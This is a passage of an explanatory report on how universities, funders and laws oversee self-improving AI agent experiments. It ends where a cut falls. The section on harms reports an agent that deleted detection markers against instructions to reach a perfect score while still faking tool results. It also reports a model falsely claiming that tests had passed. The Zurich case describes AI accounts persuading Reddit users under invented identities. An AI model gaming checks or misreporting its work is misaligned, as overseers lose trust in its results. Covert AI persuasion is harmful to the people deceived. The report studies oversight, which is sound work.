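# University Ethics Review and Funding Conditions for Self-Improving Agent Experiments

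## What is a self-improving agent experiment, and who at a university checks it now?

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes its own code, instructions or model weights, tests the result and builds on the changes it keeps. "Agent" means a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and keep working until it finishes a task. People have written about machines that improve themselves since the 1960s, but for decades nobody could build one that did much. Then language models became good at writing software, and because an agent is largely software, agents could begin to modify their own code.

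University groups now run experiments of this kind. In the United States, no human-subjects committee has to approve them, because the subject is a program. Universities also answer to many other bodies, such as biosafety committees and grant agencies. Whether any of these could sensibly oversee this work depends heavily on what the experiments involve.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One well-known academic project takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. For real AI systems such proofs are out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof and put testing in its place. They worked at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI. From evolution they borrowed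 the idea of keeping a whole population of agents, which they call the archive. One round goes like this:

1. An outer program, which the agents cannot edit, picks a parent from the archive. High scorers get picked more often and agents that already have many working offspring less often, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature for itself.
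3. It receives that proposal back as an ordinary programming task and writes the change into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest go on to a longer test.
5. A new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The outer program discards the rest.

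The last step accepts worse scores by design. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their parents, and a system that kept only the current top scorer would have discarded them.

The starting agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic whose weights stayed frozen. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. For the Polyglot tests, the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini instead. The agents achieved these gains through rather mundane changes to themselves, such as adding an editing tool that replaces one passage instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best one.

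Some of the gain carried over to new settings. When run on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, as the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. When the researchers had the original agent do all the editing, progress tapered off early, which suggests that the agents' better coding helped them make better changes to themselves.

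These figures are out of date as measures of what AI can do. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later self-developing agent, treats the same version of SWE-bench as background because the benchmark no longer separates the leading systems.

In the original design, the researchers wrote the step that turns test logs into a proposed change, and the agent could not change that step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made it editable, so the agent can rewrite the procedure by which it improves. The paper also tested agents on tasks other than coding. Over 100 rounds, their score for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0.0 to 0.71, partly because they learned to give the answer in the right format. On a robotics task, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

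In their most interesting test, the researchers moved agents from those two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part of the agent that makes improvements and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader. An untrained improver had a median gain of zero. An improver from the earlier runs gained 0.63, and it gained 0.62 when the researchers transferred it without the task-solving code it had developed alongside. This is fairly good evidence that the improving part had itself improved, but it is not evidence of a runaway process. When the researchers ran the whole system for 200 rounds, agents with a head start from the earlier runs finished at 0.64 and agents without it at 0.61, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the rules for scoring and selection.

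### Scaffolds, weights and the size of the field

All of these changes were made to the scaffold, the program around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, did not change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, divides the field into changes to the scaffold and changes to the weights.

Whether an experiment changes an agent's weights or its scaffold matters for oversight in at least two ways. First, changing weights requires a model the group can download and the chips to train it, while a scaffold can be changed with a paid account at a model company. Second, scaffold changes are text, so a reviewer can read them line by line, which is not possible with a few billion changed weights.

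*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), the broadest survey of the field, sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves.

| What the system improves | Papers | Posted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including its scaffold | 393 | 74% |
| Its weights, through training on its own output | 340 | 69% |
| The evaluator that decides what counts as better | 318 | 82% |
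| AI research itself | 139 | 76% |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 | 57% |

These numbers are rough because the sample favours recent work, keyword rules did most of the sorting, and, by the survey's own estimate, about 54 of the papers are off topic. The sample also includes company papers as well as university ones. Still, the systems it covers vary widely. A chatbot that rereads its draft and an agent that rewrites its own code both count as "self-improving", and it would be odd to send them to the same committee. In nearly all of the papers, an automatic score drives the loop and a person audits the outcome. Systems that run with no human check and also change their own definition of "better" are rare.

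The narrower literature that uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is growing even faster. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 173 such records up to 17 October 2026, of which 153 dated from that year and 106 from the last seven weeks. The projects also come from many places. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists direct relatives of the Darwin Gödel Machine from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, Peking University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Any body that took on prior review (approval required before the work or its funding begins) would have a steady stream of cases.

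### Three ways such an experiment could do harm

An agent can game its own evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a clear case from a side experiment. The researchers had noticed that when Claude's input grew very long, it would sometimes write a fake command and a fake result as plain text, then say that all the tests had passed when none had run. They set the system to fix this. To score its success, they had the agent's code log special markers whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's prose, the model was imitating tool use. A perfect score was 2.0.

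Over 150 rounds, one line of agents improved legitimately and reached a score of 1.67. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, against explicit instructions. The model could still make up results, but with no markers to copy, the detector had nothing to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification. They report that gaming occurred more often when the code was visible, so hiding it helped but did not solve the problem. The agent that scored 2.0 had in effect disabled a safety check, and anyone who looked only at the score would have picked it as the best.

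Scores can also mislead when no agent cheats. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work through a loop that tests a starting system and *N* proposed changes on a fixed set of tasks, and accepts a change whenever its measured score beats the current one. Suppose that none of the changes helps at all and the scores differ only by independent random noise. The loop will still accept, on average,

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

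changes. For 99 proposals that comes to about 4.2 "improvements", and if the noise follows a normal curve, the final score will exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise. Real loops are messier, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a different acceptance rule, but any search that reports its highest scorer runs some of this risk. The remedy is to test the final agent on tasks that played no part in choosing it. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% reported doing so. In the random sample that a human coder checked, the share was 45%.

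A second danger is that the agent affects outside systems or people while it runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what running code can reach, and its developers found no sign of harmful behaviour. Other projects deliberately let the agent interact with the outside world. Razzhigaev and colleagues, most of them at Moscow institutions, describe an agent named Hope that by August 2026 had spent 161 days rewriting its own code while talking to people by email, voice, web chat, Telegram, Discord, website comments and Twitter/X. People could complain and make suggestions, and the agent decided which to act on. When users pointed out that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it found the fault and fixed its own code. That change was benign, and the operators kept a stop command and a spending limit outside the agent's control, but users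 were still talking to software whose code could change between conversations.

The third kind of harm comes after the experiment ends, when published methods speed up work elsewhere. This is downstream risk, meaning harm from the later use of a result rather than harm done while the research runs. The code for the Darwin Gödel Machine is public, and its lead author went on to develop *Hyperagents* during an internship at Meta, which hosts the code for that system. Reviewing the first project would not have given a committee in Vancouver any say over the second.

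Whether faster progress counts as harm is disputed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think that safe automation of AI research would bring its benefits sooner, and that the benefits of their own work outweigh its risks, but they also write that scaled-up versions of it could be unsafe. The size of the speedup is also uncertain. They note that newer models need only simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, so a scaffold may lose much of its value with the next model release. The transfer result in *Hyperagents* suggests a larger effect, because an improvement procedure that works on unfamiliar tasks is more worth copying than a better editing tool.

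### The bodies a project may meet

Several committees at a US university can stop research before it starts, including one for experiments on animals. The two that matter here are the institutional review board (IRB) and the institutional biosafety committee, neither of which is dedicated to software. The IRB reviews research on human subjects under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people who take part in research (45 CFR 46, subpart A). It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. The biosafety committee does a similar job for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health.

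Two administrative offices see more of the computing work. The sponsored-research office submits grant proposals in the university's name, checks that the required approvals are in place and accepts the terms of each award, but it does not normally judge the science. The IT security office protects the campus network and can disconnect a machine that causes problems, but it may have little contact with a laboratory that rents its computers from a cloud company.

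The other two bodies are outside the university. A funder chooses which proposals to pay for and can attach grant conditions, which are terms the university must follow or risk losing the money. A computing provider supplies the machines or the models, and might be a public supercomputing centre, a cloud company, or a firm such as Anthropic that sells access to a language model under its own terms of use.

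The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of a project that had little contact with this system. Its funders included the Vector Institute, the Canadian research council NSERC, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme and the philanthropy Schmidt Futures. The team used commercial models under the providers' terms. In their ethics statement for the conference that published the paper, they noted that the project had needed no IRB approval. They mention no outside reviewer in their account of the sandbox, the time limits and the monitoring of code changes.

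### Why the state AI laws do not fill the gap

Several US states have recently passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but these laws almost certainly will not apply to a university project on self-improving agents.

New York's governor signed the current version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, the law firm Cooley reported in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or begun to train such a model. Most of the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

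The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state from the law "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York's research institutions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a narrower exemption in an earlier version, which covered academic research only if the institution did not later assign it to another party. The current text omits that condition, which at least touched on the problem of university methods moving into companies.

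California's SB 53 has much the same effect through its definition of a developer. It covers developers that "trained or initiated the training" of high-compute models, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Its thresholds match New York's, at 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. Few if any universities could afford to train a model on that scale. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

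Even without New York's exclusion, these laws would not cover a project like the Darwin Gödel Machine, because they measure the computing power used for training. The researchers trained no model, so that figure was zero even though their agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. A university that fine-tuned someone else's large model would probably not be covered either, since New York's definition of a developer depends on how much computing power that person has used or intends to use.

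This may not be a drafting mistake, because legislators wrote the New York law for catastrophes, which it defines as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. A two-week run in a sandbox is far below that scale. If a university's agent caused serious harm while running on a company's frontier model, the company would have to report it to the state within 72 hours. The researchers could report it through the channel that the law opens to any member of the public, but they would not have to.

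## Why does human-subjects review leave these experiments out?

Federal agencies adopted the Common Rule in 1991, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors followed men with syphilis for decades without treating them. The rule stayed almost unchanged until 2017, when the agencies revised it largely to deal with research on stored health data and tissue samples, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

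The rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds, and many universities apply it to all their research on people. To determine whether the rule covers a project, a university's IRB office asks three questions in order: is it research, does it involve human subjects, and is it exempt? These questions come from *What is Human Subjects Research?*, a training course by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rule for research funded by the federal health department.

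### Three questions for a coding agent

Suppose a US university repeats the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, again in a sandbox and with coding tasks as the test.

These experiments are certainly research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". SACHRP, a committee that advised the US health secretary on human research until 2025, accepted that building and testing an algorithm is product development instead only if the algorithm will never leave the dataset it was built on (*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, 2022). The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers tested whether its gains carried over to other models and programming languages, so their work would count as research with or without this exception.

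Human-subjects review leaves these experiments out because they have no human subjects as the regulation defines them. Section 46.102(e)(1) in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the government's online edition of the regulation, defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information or biospecimens "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and studies them. The definition also covers a living individual whose "identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens" the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. A sandboxed coding agent does not interact with people, and the scores and logs that the researchers collect are information about a program.

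People wrote the software and bug reports in the test tasks, often under their own names. But they posted them publicly, and the rule counts information as private only if the person can reasonably expect it to stay private. Even if an IRB considered the information private, the project would probably still not need review, because the rule exempts secondary research on publicly available identifiable information.

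The definition also requires a human subject to be living. OHRP explains that this excludes research using only information or specimens from the dead. It also rules out treating the AI as the subject, because even if an agent with a name and a long memory were an individual of some sort, it would still have to be alive.

Zhang and colleagues reached the same result, writing in their ethics statement that IRB approval was "not required" because the work involved no human subjects and no personally identifiable information. This is plainly correct under the American rule, but that rule did not bind them, since they worked mainly in Canada and list no US federal agency among their funders. Canada has its own policy for research involving humans, published by three research councils, including NSERC, which helped fund the project.

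In the same statement, Zhang and colleagues also address risks unrelated to research subjects. They write that stronger coding agents could help someone produce harmful code. They discourage people from running the system outside a sandbox, and they promise to leave any component that grants elevated access to a computer out of the public release. The researchers carried out this small risk assessment of their project themselves. An American IRB could not have done most of it, even if the experiment had involved people.

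### The clause on long-range effects

Section 46.111 lists what an IRB must establish before it approves a study. Under paragraph (a)(2), the risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result". Under the same paragraph, IRBs should not count as risks any "long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in the study, such as effects on public policy.

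Downstream risk is outside the IRB's remit even when a study has human subjects. If the coding agent had worked with fifty volunteer programmers, the IRB would ask whether they had consented, whether their data was safe and whether the agent might damage their files. It could count the value of learning how agents improve as a benefit, but it would have to set aside the possibility that another group might use the published method to build something dangerous.

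Research-ethics specialists were complaining that AI research escapes review well before self-improving agents became common. In PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, Elisa Hurley, then head of a professional association for the field, gave three reasons. Companies own much of the data, much of the rest is public or stripped of names, and the worst harms fall on people who encounter the finished system. Her main example was an algorithm that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. Because it measured need by past spending, it gave Black patients less care than they should have had. The patients could be harmed without being research subjects. The first two reasons hardly matter for a sandboxed coding agent, because the experiment needs no personal data, but the third applies in full.

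SACHRP made a similar complaint in October 2022. It pointed out that both the risks and the benefits of AI research may reach everyone, but the regulations let an IRB consider only the benefits to society at large, not the risks. AI research "benefits from this discrepancy", the committee wrote, because its most important harms affect groups. The committee also saw little room for IRBs to fix this by interpreting the regulations differently.

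SACHRP recommended that the health secretary issue formal guidance rather than delete the clause. Under that guidance, the department would weigh expected benefits and harms to affected groups when deciding which AI projects to fund, before any IRB sees the study. SACHRP also warned that leaving such harms to individual universities would produce a patchwork of protections, though its reading list included a paper on Stanford's separate panel for reviewing the social effects of research. Its concerns were mostly bias, profiling and privacy, but the gap it described also applies to agents that modify themselves, which it did not discuss.

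SACHRP itself had made a reasonable case for the clause seven months earlier. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) asks how far IRBs should protect people who are not in a study but could suffer from it, such as the family of someone in a vaccine trial. The committee wanted IRBs to consider direct harm to these people when the risk is more than minimal, and it called the long-range clause a "useful boundary" for doing so. In one example, researchers study aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The study might stigmatise the families, and an IRB can reduce that risk by changing the design. The study might also lead a government to put such families under surveillance, but that depends on other people's decisions, which an IRB has little hope of predicting. SACHRP also knew that IRBs already had a reputation for taking on "all things ethical".

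Very little has since changed in the direction SACHRP wanted, and the clause was still in the regulation in June 2026. The government terminated the committee on 31 March 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee* page. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that OHRP shrank to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength.

A revision of the Common Rule is planned, but it seems to be aimed at other issues. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes a plan to reduce the burden on researchers and IRBs, partly by exempting more low-risk research. That item mentions neither AI nor downstream risk. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reports that the department had not yet published the proposal on 20 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists AI among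 the open questions about the rule, but only in relation to data. It asks whether people need more protection when their private information is used in AI development, and whether AI makes anonymous records easier to trace.

Federal agencies could, in principle, require IRB review of self-improving agent experiments without rewriting any definitions. Section 46.101(d) of the rule, in the eCFR text, lets the head of an agency require research that it funds to comply with "some or all" of the requirements, even if the rule would not otherwise cover that research. But the approval criteria concern the subjects' consent, selection, privacy and safety, so an IRB that applied them to a sandboxed agent would find almost nothing to assess. It would make more sense to borrow the procedure, such as approval before the work starts and regular review after that, and to write new criteria.

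### The Minnesota patches

An IRB can decide that a project has no human subjects even if it affects people quite badly. In 2020 two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether an attacker could slip security holes into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They used false identities to email a few patches to the people who maintain its core. Each patch appeared to fix a minor fault but would have introduced a more serious one. When a maintainer responded favourably, the researchers pointed out the flaw and offered a correct version.

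The researchers did not consult the IRB beforehand because they did not consider their work human research. They applied for review after people objected, and the IRB determined that it was not human-subjects research. Their explanation was that they had studied the patching process rather than individuals' behaviour, and had collected no personal information.

The Linux community disagreed. In April 2021, after the same research group sent another batch of poor patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university. Maintainers then had to re-examine hundreds of its earlier patches, most of which were fine. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

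The IRB's decision is defensible if one focuses on the words "about whom". In OHRP's example, a researcher asks mothers questions only about their newborn babies. The babies are human subjects and the mothers are not, because the information is about the babies. By that logic, an email exchange about a patch yields information about a review process rather than about the reviewers. But the experiment deceived particular people to see whether they would notice, and OHRP also says that research "likely involves human subjects" when an investigator interacts with people or manipulates their environment for a study, so another university's IRB could well have decided the other way.

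The case is close to what a self-improving coding agent might do. Real maintainers are a tougher test than a benchmark, so a research group might let its agent submit patches to public projects and keep the changes to the agent's own code that get more patches accepted. The agent would use up volunteers' time and might introduce faults into software that other people rely on. The group could describe this as a study of software, as the Minnesota researchers did. SACHRP's advice about protecting outsiders would not help, because it concerns studies that an IRB is already reviewing. In the programme for a workshop on risks to third parties, OHRP (2021) noted that research without human subjects can put other people at risk and typically falls outside IRB oversight.

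### Agents that talk to people

The Common Rule does apply to some experiments with self-improving agents. If a US team let an agent talk to strangers online and recorded how the strangers' opinions or behaviour changed, those strangers would be human subjects. The rule counts communication as interaction, and OHRP's course includes electronic communication in that. It would be odd not to treat the agent's messages as the researchers' own.

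But talking with an agent does not by itself make someone a human subject. Hope, an agent built in Moscow, rewrote its own code while talking to the public, and the users who complained about its duplicate messages supplied information about the agent. If a US university ran such a system and recorded only its faults, an IRB might find no human subjects, however many people the agent spoke to. If the team also measured whether users trusted the agent more after each rewrite, the same users would become subjects, though the agent could upset or mislead them equally in either study.

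Medical work is another exception. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (the title follows an executive order telling federal agencies to use this term for AI) explains that AI research needs IRB review if it meets the definition of human-subjects research in either the Common Rule or the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's rules do not distinguish between identifiable and anonymous data. An agent that improved itself at spotting disease in anonymous patient records could therefore need approval even during training.

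Where the rule applies, an IRB can suspend its approval after a study begins if the researchers break its terms or if subjects come to unexpected serious harm. Researchers must also report proposed changes and wait for approval before making them, except to remove an immediate hazard to subjects. A self-improving agent might change how it addresses people several times a day, and an IRB could hardly approve every version. It would probably have to approve limits instead, such as a list of topics, claims and personal data that no version may use, and require the team to enforce them outside the agent's control.

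At the University of Zurich, for example, a committee had jurisdiction over such a study but little power. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers there ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model guessed the user's age, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the argument. These agents did not rewrite their own code, but a self-improving agent scored on persuasion would need much the same experiment.

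A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in advance. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers went ahead anyway. They could do so because the committee's opinions were only recommendations. The forum's moderators reported that the team had switched from general arguments to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

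The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university announced that its committee would review such studies more strictly.

An American IRB could have stopped this study, but might not have. The rule exempts brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults only if the subjects agree in advance to take part and, if the experiment involves deception, to be misled. Reddit's users had agreed to neither, so the study would probably have needed a proper review. But an IRB can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. A team studying covert persuasion would certainly claim that its research was impracticable without a waiver, and some committees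 might consider an argument on an internet forum a minimal risk.

### Asking whether research can harm humans

Computer-security researchers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Their experiments on networks of hijacked computers could disrupt the machines of thousands of people they never met. The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 as ethical guidance for such work. It adapts the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the Common Rule, and adds respect for law and the public interest. It also proposes deciding whether research needs review by asking whether it can harm humans instead of whether it has human subjects. The guidance is not binding, and federal agencies kept the human-subjects criterion when they revised the Common Rule in 2017.

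The table lists answers to both questions for experiments a university might run. The answers are judgements, since no authority has ruled on most of these cases.

| Experiment | Does it have human subjects? | Could it harm humans while it runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in a closed sandbox | No | Only if the sandbox fails |
| Agent that sends patches to volunteer maintainers | Doubtful | Yes |
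| Agent that fixes itself in response to users' complaints | Depends on what the researchers record | Yes |
| Agent that tries to change strangers' opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Agent with open internet access and no planned contact with people | No | Yes, through systems that it damages or breaks into |

The Menlo wording would improve oversight of the patch-sending agent and the agent with open internet access. Both can do damage within hours, and today neither is certain to get any ethics review. The protection of an agent's users would also no longer depend on what the researchers write down.

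The word "can" is too broad, because nearly any program can harm someone under some circumstances, so a committee would need a threshold. SACHRP suggests one that might work, although it was designed for people only indirectly involved in human studies. It judges a risk by its probability, its magnitude, whether it is foreseeable and how directly the research causes it. An escape from a sandbox would be unlikely in a well-run laboratory, but it is foreseeable, could be serious and would follow directly from the experiment. A committee could fairly ask about this risk if at least one member understood sandboxes.

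Downstream risk fails the last of those tests. If a company adopts a university's self-improvement method and builds something dangerous, the harm may be serious and foreseeable, but it depends on what the company decides to do. SACHRP would exclude it as causally remote. A committee could drop that limit, but then the Menlo question would cover almost all research that makes AI more capable, and the committee would have to predict how other people will use each result.

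A committee that asked only about harm to humans would also miss an agent that games its own evaluation. When one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents removed the markers that exposed its false claims, it harmed nobody. The harm would come later, if someone trusted the score and used the agent. The committee would therefore have had no reason to look at how the researchers checked that score.

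## Can a university review AI research for its effects on society?

Since 2020, Stanford University has been trying to review AI research for its effects on society. Its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gives grants to the university's own researchers, and many of these grants require applicants to first complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The idea came out of a rejected grant application. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that institutional review boards (IRBs) look at risks to human subjects and not at risks to society. Bernstein and his colleagues could not change what IRBs may consider, so they attached their review to funding, which nearly every researcher needs.

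### From statement to grant

In the process described in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), applicants add a statement of about a page to their proposal. For each risk, they describe the possible harm, give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and explain how they will apply that principle in their project. The founders began requiring these principles and commitments because early applicants had used their statements to argue that the risks were unlikely.

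HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards only the ones it wants to fund. Two members of a faculty panel read each forwarded proposal, one from its broad field and one from a different field. They write comments and give a private score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects straight away and asks the other teams to respond.

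The first comments are anonymous to avoid damaging relations between colleagues, and a chair then handles the correspondence. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, and the researchers add their replies and promises to the original statement. The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the money.

Teams must go through the review, but the panel's conclusions are only advice. If the panel and a team cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides, according to Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* for applicants.

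In one case, a team wanted to develop sensors that detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that employers or repressive governments could use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team's reply covered data protection but not what might happen once companies sold the technology. After more discussion, the researchers agreed to explain in every paper from the project why the privacy features mattered, and the panel accepted. This seems a rather weak safeguard, since a company could still leave those features out.

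### What the first year showed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response from all 6 of the large projects and 10 of the small ones, or 39% overall. It eventually supported every project.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 seed proposals. The most common were:

| Issue | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel raised it as new |
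|---|---|---|
| Unequal representation in data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use, meaning deliberate use for harm | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel found risks that the researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 proposals, but offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only 6. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding how much each concern mattered.

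The evaluation team surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects and heard back from 23 projects. Interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty then spoke to 16 people. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those whose projects had passed without further discussion would do so only if they had to.

In the same survey, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, though with so few replies the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Only four interviewees could name a concrete change, but six more were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, did change her project. Her team was designing buildings that sense how their occupants are feeling, and the panel worried that employers would use the system to watch their staff. In Stanford HAI's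 *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), she says the team expanded its research on privacy as a result.

These results suggest that researchers will tolerate such a review, but they are weak evidence that it changes research and no evidence that it prevents harm. There was no comparison group, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Bernstein and colleagues report that a few people had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR, so the sample may have been unusually sympathetic. The survey also took place before most projects had produced anything that could hurt anyone. Detecting avoided harm would require following reviewed and unreviewed projects for years, and 41 projects would probably still be too few because most academic projects never cause visible harm.

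### Five years of reviews

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million in research funding. Stanford HAI (2024) reported these figures to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which had asked for advice on research ethics. The statement form now included common concerns and questions, such as what could go wrong if the tool malfunctioned. The panel also described its job as coaching, although its members had tended to write like journal reviewers early on.

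Bias was a concern in 80% of the HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Misuse has probably become a more common concern. In the first year's seed proposals, researchers raised it ten times and the panel eight times, so it came up in at most 51% of them, but the categories may have changed since then.

One case from these years resembles the problem of self-improving agents. Researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, and while writing their statement they realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel voluntarily, and the ESR began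 work on a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is the best example of the review working as its founders intended, although the account comes from the people who run it.

Running the review mainly takes skilled people's time, and Stanford HAI gives no dollar figure for it. With two readers per proposal, 160 proposals required at least 320 readings, not counting meetings or replies. David Magnus, one of the founders, told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that the biggest challenge would be going from 40 proposals to 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff or junior researchers could screen proposals first and halve the faculty's workload. The advice to NSF was to add one or two people to its existing review panels, which might take less time than a separate process.

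NSF also helped fund Stanford's ESR, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported its expansion, according to *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022), an announcement from CASBS, the Stanford centre that administers the review.

The ESR is still running. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* required applicants to submit a statement, as did its *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 projects of up to $75,000 each. The 2026 call lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. But the review does not seem to cover everything HAI funds. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, also from 2026, requires one to three paragraphs on ethics but does not mention a panel.

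There is little sign that other universities have made grants depend on a review like this. Stanford Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023) reports that several large technology companies were using the ESR as a model and that the European Commission's ethics service was studying it, but names no other university. Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah have pools of experts who can advise on research ethics, according to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024). Such advice is useful to researchers who seek it, but the ESR was tied to funding so that it would also include researchers who don't.

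### A statement for a self-improving agent

Suppose a team applies for a $75,000 grant to run an experiment like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Following Stanford's form, its statement might read:

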